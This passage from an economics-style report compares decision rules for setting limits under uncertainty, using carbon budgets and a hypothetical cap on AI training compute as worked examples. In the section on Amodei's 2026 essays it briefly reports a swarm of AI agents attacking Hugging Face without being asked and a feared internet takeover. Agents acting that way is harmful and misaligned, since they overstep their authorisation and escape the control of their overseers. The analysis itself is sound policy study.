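Raising the limit reduces the first regret and increases the second. They are equal when x is 2.5, so the rule sets the limit at 10^26.5, where the largest regret is 5.5v. This limit depends on the highest possible safe total. If that were 10^30, the limit would be 10^25.5.

### Using each expert's distribution

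These rules throw away everything the experts said about likelihood. Other rules keep it. Writing E for the average result that each expert expects from a limit x factors of ten above 10^24, we have

- cautious expert: E = (3x − x²)v/6, for x up to 6;
- optimistic expert: E = vx for x up to 2, and E = (6 + 5x − x²)v/6 for x between 2 and 8.

The optimistic expert's formula changes at 10^26 because he sees no danger below that point. The table gives the results for four limits. Regret here is the gap between a limit's average result and the best average result the regulator could have had if she had known which expert was right.

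| Limit in FLOP | Cautious expert | Optimistic expert | Equal-weight average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.04v |
| 10^25.5 | 0.38v | 1.5v | 0.94v | 0.54v |
| 10^26 | 0.33v | 2v | 1.17v | 0.04v |
| 10^26.5 | 0.21v | 2.04v | 1.13v | 0.17v |

*Maxmin expected utility* applies worst-case reasoning to the experts instead of the outcomes. For each limit, the regulator takes the lowest average result that any expert expects, then picks the limit with the highest such value. The cautious expert expects the lowest average for every limit above 10^24, so the rule uses only his averages there and gives a limit of 10^25.5. It is less strict than maximin because it uses his probabilities, which make a safe total close to 10^24 unlikely.

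An expected-value rule that weights the two experts equally sets the limit at 10^26. Just below that limit, each further factor of ten would gain v according to the optimistic expert and lose v/6 according to the cautious one, so raising the limit is worthwhile. Just above it, the optimistic expert also sees some danger and expects a gain of only v/6, which the cautious expert's expected loss cancels. Any further increase makes the average worse.

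Minimax regret also gives a limit of 10^26 when the regulator measures regret against each expert's best average result. At that limit, her regret is v/24 whichever expert is right. A lower limit would increase her regret if the optimistic expert is right, and a higher limit would increase it if the cautious expert is right.

In the *smooth ambiguity* model, which Heal and Millner also describe, the regulator gives each expert a weight but counts poor averages more heavily than good ones. The limit here lies between 10^25.5 and 10^26, depending on how much more heavily she counts the poor ones.

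She could also rule out some limits without choosing a single number. *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree* (2022) uses *belief dominance*, under which one option beats another only if it does at least as well under every expert's beliefs. In the running example, both experts prefer 10^25.5 to anything lower and 10^26.5 to anything higher. They therefore disagree only about limits within one factor of ten, although their ranges cover eight.

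### Robust decision making

In *robust decision making*, an analyst starts with the options and simulates each one under many combinations of assumptions. The analyst finds the conditions in which each option fails and looks for one that does reasonably well under most of the combinations. This requires a model, a set of possible futures and a standard for what counts as acceptable. The result is often a short list of options and their trade-offs, and the decision-maker still has to choose among them.

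Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, tested this approach on a simulated lake with an unknown pollution threshold, like the one in Brozović and Schlenker's model, except that the switch to the worse state may be permanent. They compared an expected-utility strategy and a precautionary one with three forms of robust decision making:

- giving up some expected performance so that the result depends less on the assumptions;
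- *satisficing*, or meeting a minimum standard in as many futures as possible;
- keeping options open.

Lempert and Collins found that all three robust approaches led to similar strategies. They conclude that these approaches capture the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its shortcomings. They also found that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and the decision-maker has a wide enough range of options.

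The condition about options matters in the running example, where the regulator can set only one number and robustness adds little. Moving from 10^26 to 10^25.5 would lower the equal-weight average by 0.23v and improve the cautious expert's result by only 0.04v. Satisficing also gives a rather arbitrary answer. Whatever the size of D, the limit that meets the standard in the most futures is 10^25 if the standard is a benefit of at least v, and 10^26 if it is at least 2v. A regulator who could combine a limit with testing or staged increases would have more to gain.

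Later lake studies support the same conclusion. In *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem with a deeply uncertain threshold response*, the strategy with the highest expected utility performs much worse once the analysts stop assuming that their probabilities are right. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, use the lake to study a harder case, in which the parties disagree about what problem they are trying to solve.

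Two formal rules from finance, *limited degree of confidence* and *safety first*, give worst cases more weight than expected utility does, while still counting average performance. In a version of the DICE climate-economy model with a possible climate threshold, both rules favour more near-term spending on emission cuts. They also increase the value of reducing the uncertainty.

### Carbon budgets under three rules

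The choice of rule can change a carbon budget a great deal. Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni (2015), in *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report*, applied three rules to evidence from the IPCC's reports of 2013 and 2014. They used about 750 simulations from economic models for the cost of cutting emissions, 38 climate models for warming, and 20 published estimates of the damage warming would do to the world economy.

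Drouet and colleagues sorted this evidence into rival models. Economic models that describe the whole economy usually give higher costs than those that describe energy technologies in detail. The climate models fell into two groups according to how finely they represent the ocean. Few damage estimates go beyond 3 °C, so Drouet and colleagues fitted three curves to them, one with a term that rises with the square of warming, one exponential, and one with a term that rises with the sixth power. Between 3 °C and 4 °C, a squared term grows 1.8-fold and a sixth-power term 5.6-fold, so curves that fit the same data can give very different damages at high warming.

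Two kinds of cost model, two of climate model and three damage curves make twelve combinations. Each combination gives a probability distribution for future income under a given carbon budget. Drouet and colleagues then searched for the best budget for 2010 to 2100, between 500 and 6,000 gigatonnes of CO2, under each rule:

- *Subjective expected utility* averages over all the outcomes, with equal weight on the rival models.
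- *Maxmin expected utility* uses the average result under the most pessimistic combination of models.
- *Maxmin*, the same rule as maximin, uses the lowest consumption per person that any model gives for each year.

Changing the rule moved the chosen budget by 500 to almost 2,000 gigatonnes, depending on the other assumptions, which is equivalent to 0.25 to 1 °C of warming. The budgets that Forster and colleagues give for a 10% and a 90% chance of staying below 2 °C differ by 1,700 gigatonnes, so the choice of rule can matter about as much as the physical uncertainty in that range. The choice of rule also mattered as much as how heavily the decision-maker discounts the future.

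In Drouet and colleagues' study, maxmin expected utility gave much stricter carbon budgets than subjective expected utility, mainly because of disagreement over the damage curves. Under subjective expected utility, no combination of preferences they tried made a 2 °C budget the best choice.

Maxmin never gave a very large or very small carbon budget. A strict budget has its own bad worst case, in which cutting emissions turns out to be extremely expensive. The running example has no such worst case, because a limit of 10^24 guarantees a result of zero.

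### Newer estimates of damage

The finding about 2 °C hasn't held up well. In 2026, Gasser and colleagues used newer damage estimates to calculate an expected-value policy, which has a median peak warming of 1.5 °C. So a decision-maker no longer needs an unusual rule to justify a strict carbon budget, although the choice of rule still affects how strict the budget is.

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 climate-economy models by combining published components, including five damage functions and five scenarios for population and growth. They found the best policy for each model, then tested all 100 policies in all 100 models. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reaches net-zero CO2 emissions by 2050. The policy that maximises average welfare, with equal weight on every model, gets there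 nearly thirty years later.

Under the minimax regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2 °C and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6 °C across the models. Across all 10,000 pairings of policy and model, it reaches as much as 5 °C. Emitting about 1,800 gigatonnes too much CO2 causes four times as much regret on average as emitting that much too little, and the largest regret is fifteen times as great. The worst cases come from damage functions in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

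The thirty-year gap may overstate the effect of guarding against the worst case. The policy that Rennels and colleagues found to have the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. Because the best achievable welfare in each model is fixed, that policy should also have the highest average welfare, provided both calculations use equal weights, the same units and the same list of policies. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from how the regret calculation converts welfare into regret, or from the fact that it considers only 100 candidate policies.

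In a draft paper, *Using CMIP6 temperature emulators for optimal climate policy under model uncertainty*, Römer, Huang and Römer (2025) find a smaller effect. They combine one economic model with 31 climate models. If a planner were certain of a single climate model, the best date for full mitigation would range from 2050 to 2120, depending on the model. If the planner weights the models equally, the best date is 2075.

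Römer and colleagues then let the planner distrust the weights. The planner imagines that the probabilities are less favourable than the starting weights, with a penalty for straying far from them. This multiplies the weight of each model by exp(−V/κ), where V is welfare under that model and κ is the size of the penalty. A smaller κ means more distrust. At the smallest κ they tried, full mitigation comes earlier, in 2060. When they instead start from weights based on how well each model matched past temperatures, distrust has much less effect, because the hottest models start with little weight.

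In the running example, distrust can change the weights through the same adjustment without changing the limit. With κ equal to v, a regulator who starts with equal weights would act, at a limit of 10^26, as if the cautious expert had an 84% chance of being right, but her best limit would still be 10^26.

### Ambiguity about the cost of a limit

In these results, aversion to ambiguity mostly leads to stricter limits because the ambiguity is mostly about the harm. It can lead to a looser limit when people are unsure what the limit itself will cost. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a publisher's summary of a study by Liu, Wang and Zhang, reports these effects separately. Without ambiguity, the best policy in their model cuts emissions by 51.5%. Aversion to ambiguity raises the cut to 56.9% when the ambiguity is about climate sensitivity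 and to 54.1% when it is about damage, but lowers it to 48.8% when it is about the cost of cutting emissions.

The business school EDHEC (2023) summarises a study with a similar result. When the cost of abatement or the rate of economic growth is uncertain, increasing emission cuts gradually is better than increasing them steeply under several rules other than expected utility. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that having few cost functions to choose from limits their analysis. Their set of models may therefore make strict policies look safer than they are.

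Maximin's recommendation can also reverse. Suppose that without a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP, society might suffer a loss of 4v, say from a pandemic, that the resulting model would have prevented. The worst outcome under a limit of 10^24 would then be −4v, while the worst under 10^26 would still be −3v, so maximin would rule out 10^24. It would also rank 10^26 and all higher limits equally, because they have the same worst outcome.

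### Adding an expert or an option

Suppose a third expert, more pessimistic than the others, gives a log-uniform range from 10^22 to 10^28. He expects a loss from every limit above 10^24, since even the best of them has too high a chance of overshoot. The rules respond very differently:

| Rule | Limit with two experts | Limit with the pessimist added |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 10^25.5 | 10^22 |
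| Minimax regret across experts | 10^26 | about 10^25 |
| Equal-weight expected value | 10^26 | 10^26 |

Maximin and maxmin expected utility give the most pessimistic expert a veto. The regulator then has to decide who counts as a credible expert, and that decision largely determines the limit that the rule was supposed to set. This problem is similar to the dispute over Gardiner's condition that the feared outcomes be realistic.

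In *Climate Policies Under Climate Model Uncertainty*, Rezai and van der Ploeg (2017) tested the opposite case, adding an extremely optimistic model. They first combined one economic model with the temperature equations of three well-known climate-economy models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, and found the best policy for each. They then added a "sceptic" model, which assumes, contrary to all scientific evidence, that burning fossil fuels causes no warming.

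Maximin selected the DICE policy, the strictest of the four, with or without the sceptic model. Minimax regret selected the FUND policy without the sceptic model and the PAGE policy with it, because a strict policy would waste more money if the sceptics were right. Including the sceptic model, which has no evidence behind it, raised the carbon budget by only 6%, from about 2,000 to 2,130 gigatonnes of CO2, and neither rule selected the sceptics' own policy.

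A stranger weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can affect the result. In the example with the two original experts, suppose someone proposes inspections without any limit on training runs. The optimistic expert thinks this would be worth 3v on average, and the cautious expert thinks −v. The largest regret from adopting it is 1.38v, so the regulator rejects it. But regret under the optimistic expert's view is now measured against 3v. A limit of 10^26 falls v short of that, and a limit of 10^26.5 falls only 0.96v short, so the rule now returns 10^26.5 instead of 10^26. The limit has roughly tripled because of a rejected proposal, although the regulator has learned nothing new about the danger. Someone who wanted a higher limit could exploit this by proposing schemes that look wonderful under optimistic assumptions.

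### The case for averaging

Defenders of expected utility say that disputed probabilities need no special rule. If the experts disagree, the regulator can average their distributions, weighting each by how much she trusts the expert, and proceed as usual. The main argument for this comes from Savage, who proved in 1954 that anyone who follows several plausible principles of consistent choice acts as if she had a probability for every outcome and maximised expected utility. On this view, even someone with no information should assign probabilities.

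The best-known challenge comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiments. In a simple version, people can bet on a fair coin or on a coin with an unknown bias. Many prefer the fair coin whether they are betting on heads or on tails. No probabilities fit this preference, because heads and tails on the unknown coin would each have to be less likely than one half, yet their probabilities must sum to one. Many economists regard the preference as a mistake. Ellsberg thought it could be reasonable, and Savage himself recommended his theory only for "small worlds" in which people can foresee the possible consequences of their choices. Heal and Millner think that reasonable people can disagree about this and that policy analysis should therefore include both approaches.

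Another objection is that averaging hides the disagreement. *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree* makes this criticism of earlier methods. At a limit of 10^26, the averaged distribution gives a 17% chance of overshoot, but the cautious expert puts it at 33% and the optimistic expert at zero. The objection is a good reason to publish the separate estimates, but it doesn't show that a decision based on the average is wrong.

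Averaging also doesn't always require precise weights. With the two original experts, the best limit is 10^26 for any weight on the cautious expert between 50% and 86%, so the regulator could leave much of the argument about weights unresolved. If the pessimist is included and the other two experts share the remaining weight equally, the limit stays at 10^26 until his weight reaches about 45%. At about 47%, however, it falls almost 10,000-fold, to 10^22. Near that point, the regulator would need to justify a difference of one or two percentage points in his weight.

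## The value of waiting for better information

The rules described so far set the limit once, using today's evidence, so they leave out the option value of starting with a low limit that a regulator can raise later.

### Choices that people can't undo

The economists Kenneth Arrow, Anthony Fisher and Claude Henry described the problem in 1974, Arrow and Fisher together and Henry separately. Suppose a government must decide how much of a wild valley to develop now and how much to develop later, without knowing how much people will value the wilderness in future. Development is permanent, but if the government preserves the valley, it can still develop it later.

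The government can preserve the valley for now, find out more, and develop it only if the wilderness turns out to be worth little. A simple comparison between the expected benefits of developing the valley now and preserving it for good leaves out this option, so it undervalues preservation. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis defines the missing amount, the *quasi-option value*, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

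In Arrow and Fisher's model, even a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about average results, has a reason to hold back.

### A two-period example

Suppose the safe total for a training run is either 10^25 FLOP, with probability 0.3, or 10^28 FLOP, with probability 0.7. A regulator chooses between two limits in each of two periods. A low limit of 10^25 is safe in both cases and brings a benefit of 1 per period. A high limit of 10^28 brings a benefit of 4 per period if it is safe. If it isn't, society loses 10 and the game ends.

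She can follow one of three plans:

- high limit from the start: 0.7 × (4 + 4) − 0.3 × 10 = 2.6;
- low limit in both periods: 1 + 1 = 2;
- low limit first, then whichever limit the evidence supports: 1 + 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.1.

The last plan assumes that researchers will have found the safe total by the end of the first period. A regulator who compared only the first two plans would choose the high limit and accept a 30% chance of disaster, although the expected value of waiting is 1.5 higher. If the safe total is high, waiting leaves her 3 worse off, because she gets 1 instead of 4 in the first period. If it is low, waiting leaves her 12 better off, because she gets 2 instead of losing 10. Weighted by probability, the loss is 2.1 and the gain is 3.6.

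Economists measure the benefit of waiting in two ways that are easy to confuse. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to preserve, which is 4.1 − 2 = 2.1 in the example. The option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for business investments is the net value of preserving when learning is possible, here 4.1 − 2.6 = 1.5. A regulator deciding whether to wait needs the second measure, because quasi-option value can be large even when going ahead at once is better.

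### How good the information has to be

The research may not produce an answer by the second period. In that case the regulator should keep the low limit, because a high limit for one period has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2. If q is the chance of an answer, waiting is worth 2 + 2.1q, which is more than 2.6 only if q is above about 29%.

A test may also give the wrong answer. Suppose it always gives a result, but the result is right only with probability a, whichever safe total is true. If the regulator follows the result, waiting is worth 5.4a − 1.3. Waiting is therefore worth 3.02 if the test is right 80% of the time, and it is better than setting a high limit now only if the test is right more than 72% of the time. If the test is right only 60% of the time, she should ignore it. Even a good result would raise her confidence in the high limit only from 70% to 78%, and she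 would need 79% to justify a high limit for the one remaining period.

Waiting may bring losses that the example leaves out, such as those caused by a rival who doesn't wait. If a certain answer is on the way, she should still wait as long as these extra losses are no more than 1.5. If overshoot caused a loss of less than 5 instead of 10, going ahead at once would be better than waiting, even for a certain answer.

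### The running example with a second period

In the running example, the regulator can choose any limit between 10^24 and 10^30. Hanemann (1989) warned in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about option value need modifying when the choice is a matter of degree, so we should check how they apply here.

Suppose the benefits arise in each of two periods, D is still 3v, and overshoot in the first period ends everything. If the regulator expects to learn nothing, her best limit is 10^26.25 for both periods. This is higher than the one-period limit of 10^25.5 because the benefits now count twice and the loss D only once. If she expects to know the safe total exactly by the second period, her best first-period limit is 10^25, about 18 times lower than if she expects to learn nothing.

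The marginal condition explains the drop. Raising the first limit slightly puts the same amount at stake, the benefits of both periods and D, whether or not she expects to learn. But if she expects to learn, the increase brings a benefit only in the first period, because in the second she will set the limit at the true safe total anyway.

Her average result with learning is 3.25v, compared with 1.69v without it. If she expects to learn but still starts at 10^26.25, she gets 2.86v, which is less than the 3v she would get by permitting nothing above 10^24 in the first period. A longer future strengthens the case for a lower first limit. With nine periods after the discovery instead of one, the best first limit is 10^24.3.

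### When expected learning doesn't justify a tighter limit

The prospect of learning more later doesn't always call for more caution now. Larry Epstein gave a general test for when it does in 1980. Let p be the probability that the regulator will later assign to a low safe total. Let M(p) be the total effect of raising today's limit slightly, assuming she makes the best choice later given p.

If the regulator learns nothing, p and M stay where they are today. If she learns something, p may rise or fall, but its average must equal today's value, since otherwise she should already have changed her mind. Today's limit then depends on the average of M(p). Suppose M is 1 when p is zero, 0 when p is one half and −3 when p is one. If she now thinks the two cases equally likely, the effect of raising the limit is 0 without learning but averages −1 if she is about to find out the truth, so she should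 set a tighter limit. If M curved the other way, for example with values of −1 when p is zero and 3 when p is one, the prospect of learning would justify a looser limit.

Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found in 2000 that people's attitudes to risk can determine whether the prospect of better information justifies more or less caution now. In their model, consumption today adds to a pollutant whose harm is unknown, and people can consume less later if the news is bad. Better information makes resources kept for later more useful, which is a reason to consume less now. But it also makes people better off in future, because they will handle the problem more skilfully, and that is a reason to sacrifice less today.

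They showed that, for a broad class of preferences, the first effect dominates only if *prudence*, which measures how strongly people save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their aversion to risk. With the formula for well-being in Jones's model, this requires γ to be below 1. Jones's tables use values from 1 to 3, and at 2 or 3 the prospect of learning would justify more pollution now. The argument for waiting is therefore much weaker for harms that build up slowly and that people can offset later. It still holds in the two-period example, where nobody can make up for an overshoot by being careful afterwards.

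Precaution can also be hard to reverse. The OECD chapter points out that investment and policy costs may be irreversible, as when a fishery has bought boats with no other use. A country that builds equipment to cut its emissions can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. In the 1990s, Charles Kolstad compared the two kinds of irreversibility in climate models and found that sunk investment in abatement could matter more than the persistence of CO2, so the prospect of learning could favour somewhat less abatement at first.

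In a related 1997 result, Alistair and David Ulph showed that Epstein's test is inconclusive even in a simple model of global warming. The irreversibility of emissions is a clear reason to emit less now if governments might later wish they could emit less than zero. If they would only want to emit somewhat less, they can do so then. The first case looks more likely now than it did in 1997, because the 1.5 °C budget is nearly gone.

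A low limit on training compute would cause unrecoverable losses, including data centres that stand idle while their chips become obsolete and researchers who leave the field. These losses seem closer to the money spent on unwanted abatement equipment than to a catastrophe, so they count more heavily against a low limit when the feared harm is moderate.

### Hedging against an unknown carbon target

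Minh Ha-Duong, Michael Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade studied climate policy in 1997, when governments had agreed to stabilise the concentration of CO2 but not at what level. In their model, governments learn the right ceiling only later. Power stations and buildings last for decades, so changing them quickly costs more than changing them slowly. They found that uncertainty about the ceiling, combined with this inertia, favours earlier cuts, because switching late to a strict ceiling is so expensive.

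Suppose the world emits 40 gigatonnes of CO2 a year, the true budget is either 600 or 1,200 gigatonnes, and scientists will know which in ten years. If emissions stay flat until then, the world will use 400 gigatonnes. If the budget turns out to be 600, emissions would then have to fall in a straight line to zero within another ten years, by 4 gigatonnes a year. If emissions instead fall by 0.8 gigatonnes a year from the start, the world will use 360 gigatonnes in the first decade. With a budget of 600, it would then have 15 more years to reach zero, cutting 2.1 gigatonnes a year. If the budget turns out to be 1,200, the early cuts would have been unnecessary but fairly small.

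Kolstad and Ha-Duong's group both start from the fact that equipment lasts a long time. This is a reason against early action if the equipment that might be wasted is a wind farm, and a reason for it if the equipment is a new coal plant. Which effect is larger depends on the costs in the model, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle an argument about climate policy.

Learning also affects how a policy should change over time. Daniel, Litterman and Wagner argued in 2019 that the carbon price should start high and then fall, partly because cutting emissions is a kind of insurance, which is worth less as uncertainty shrinks. Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen (2021), in *On Current and Future Carbon Prices in a Risky World*, confirm that part of the best carbon price falls as people learn about the damage. But damage grows with the economy, and under plausible assumptions this outweighs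 the fall, so the price still rises, though more slowly than it would without learning. Olijslagers and his coauthors recommend committing to a rising path in advance, because when firms can't predict the price, putting off green investment has option value for them.

### Gradual adoption of a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to AI. In their model, many sectors of the economy can adopt a new technology that raises productivity but might be misused, and society learns about the danger over time. If things go wrong, some sectors can't return to the old technology. The best policy is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and faster as confidence grows.

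They also find that faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly, if the damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity. The two-period example shows the same effect. If the benefit of the high limit doubles to 8 and the loss doubles to 20, going ahead is worth 5.2 and waiting for a certain answer is worth 6.9, so the advantage of waiting rises from 1.5 to 1.7. But if the original loss is only 3, going ahead is already better by 0.6, and doubling both the benefit and the loss raises that advantage to 2.5. More powerful AI is therefore a reason to delay only for people who already think the possible damage is large.

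In this model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too fast when they don't bear all of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a rule that treats every sector alike helps but usually can't produce the best outcome. A cap on training compute is such a rule, since it limits a model for medical research and one for writing advertisements equally.

These results depend on society learning while it waits. Gans (2024) examines how fast people should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, and finds that the answer depends on how they learn about those harms. If they learn mainly by using AI, delaying adoption also delays learning, so faster adoption may be better as long as they can reverse it. This argument applies better to harms such as biased hiring software than to a catastrophe.

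### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how long to delay superintelligence. He compares developing it to a risky operation for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. The patient may want to wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

He considers only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of everyone dying was below 97%. That threshold would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

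When delay makes the launch safer, the question becomes how long to wait. These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where safety progress means the proportion of the remaining risk that researchers remove each year:

| Safety progress per year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
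| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

We can roughly check one entry by hand. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. During that year, people have a one-in-40 chance of dying from other causes. This matters in the 80% of cases where the launch would have gone well, so the loss is also 2 points. The two almost cancel, so the best delay is short. With an initial risk of 50%, waiting a year lowers the risk by 5 points and the loss is only 1.25 points, so the best delay is nine years.

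For high initial risks, the longest delays tend to occur when safety progress is slow but real, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. A discount rate of 3% a year changes the best policy from launching at once to never launching when the risk is 50% and there is no safety progress.

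Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In one version of his model, researchers remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause often ends when one of these faster periods ends, after 0.3 or 1.3 years. In several scenarios, he finds it best for developers to build such a system sooner than they otherwise would and then pause before full deployment.

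Most of these delays are valuable because research makes the system safer, which in this report's terms raises the safe total. Option value comes from learning what the safe total is. Bostrom separates the two by adding safety tests. The developer starts out not knowing which of seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, is the true one, and a test fails with a probability equal to the system's current risk. In one scenario, the system becomes available after five years, and tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, the system is available immediately, and tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%.

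Tests raise expected well-being in all eight of his scenarios, even those where the risk goes up. A test that shows a system is fairly safe saves years of unnecessary waiting. A regulator who expects useful tests should therefore announce what she will do after each result instead of fixing a date in advance.

The conclusions about haste depend heavily on leaving out people who aren't born yet. If future generations count, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays could then be worthwhile. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't argue that the paper's stance is the correct one. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher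 ones.

### Amodei's case for an extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

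Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models can teach researchers a great deal. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

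In terms of the two-period example, Amodei is in effect claiming that q, the chance that waiting brings an answer, was below 29% in 2023 and is well above that now. That is plausible, but if researchers can learn about the danger only from advanced models, they have to build models close to the danger first, and nobody knows where it starts.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for

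- better day-to-day operations at AI companies;
- alignment;
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model;
- more testing and evaluation.

Interpretability and testing could show how dangerous a model is, while alignment and better operations could make it less dangerous. But none of this would directly give a regulator a safe number of FLOP, and neither does the evidence from past training runs.

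Whether a year or two is enough depends on how fast the research goes. At Bostrom's rates of progress, a 20% risk would fall to 1% in 1.3 years if researchers removed 90% of the remaining risk each year, 4.3 years if they removed half, and 28 years if they removed 10%. Removing half each year would bring the risk down to 5% after two years. Nobody has measured the actual rate, and most of the disagreement over Amodei's proposal is about how high it is.

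### Waiting periods since November 2026

That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed laws that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. It also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and said the delay had helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

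In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks a two-week wait is far too short. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei originally wanted. Even then, the waits would delay progress by the full amount only if developers couldn't do other useful work on the next model in the meantime.

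Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers aren't close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Amodei and Lifland both accept that waiting has value, but if Lifland is right about the pace of research, a short delay would probably end before researchers had an answer, and the regulator would face the same choice again.

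### What delay costs

People die while they wait for treatments that better AI might bring. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, according to Bostrom, or 62 million a year. If an earlier launch would have prevented 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 620,000 more deaths. No one knows the right percentage. A limit on the largest training runs would also still let people use existing models for medical research.

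Developers who wait also lose money and competitive position. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and that Amodei thought the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. But it adds that nobody outside Anthropic can check the six-week delay, because only the company knew the original date. Uncertain rules can also discourage work. Gans cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of legal liability.

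Delay can make the later decision more dangerous. Bostrom warns that if chips and training methods keep improving during a pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ends. The safe total may also fall during the wait. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a two-year wait would cut the safe total to a ninth. A limit of 10^25 that was safe at the start of the two-period example would then be too high by the end.

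A temporary limit may also become permanent. Finding that a higher limit is safe is worth less if politicians only sometimes raise the limit in response. In the two-period example, if there is an even chance of getting an answer and an even chance of acting on good news, waiting is worth 2.5, slightly less than going ahead at once. Bostrom lists a pause becoming permanent among the ways a pause could go wrong, along with pausing too early and leaving people less willing to pause again when it matters.

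In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments that think transformative AI is possible should try to keep as many options open as they can. A government that allows larger runs could still keep some ability to tighten the rules, for example by tracking where the chips are and hiring people who can test models. That would cost less than a low limit, but it would help only if a warning came before the harm.

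## Raising and revising a limit near an unknown threshold

Waiting for outside research has option value, but using compute can also show how much is safe. When developers train a larger model than anyone has before and it does no harm, the regulator learns that the safe total is at least that large.

### What a safe run rules out

This inference is strongest when the threshold is fixed and harm follows at once. Every level already reached without harm must then be safe, so the regulator can remove those levels from her distribution and rescale the rest. In the running example, 45% of the probability lay below Grok 4's run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If none of the runs so far caused the harm the limit is meant to prevent, the safe total S must lie between 5 × 10^26 and 10^30, with the probability spread evenly over the remaining 3.3 factors of ten.

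Under this distribution, the next step is more dangerous than the first one was, even though the steps so far have been safe. The hazard has risen from 17% per factor of ten at the bottom of the range to 30% now, because the range has a fixed top and S must lie somewhere in what is left.

Safe steps are more reassuring if the regulator is unsure how dangerous each step is. Suppose she considers two theories equally likely, one in which every tenfold increase has a 50% chance of causing the harm and one in which every increase has a 5% chance. Before the first step, she estimates the risk at 27.5%. After three safe steps, the 50% theory looks much less plausible, and her estimate for the fourth step falls to 11%. With D at 3v, the fourth step would bring an average gain of about 0.25v, compared with an average loss of 1.33v under the log-uniform distribution.

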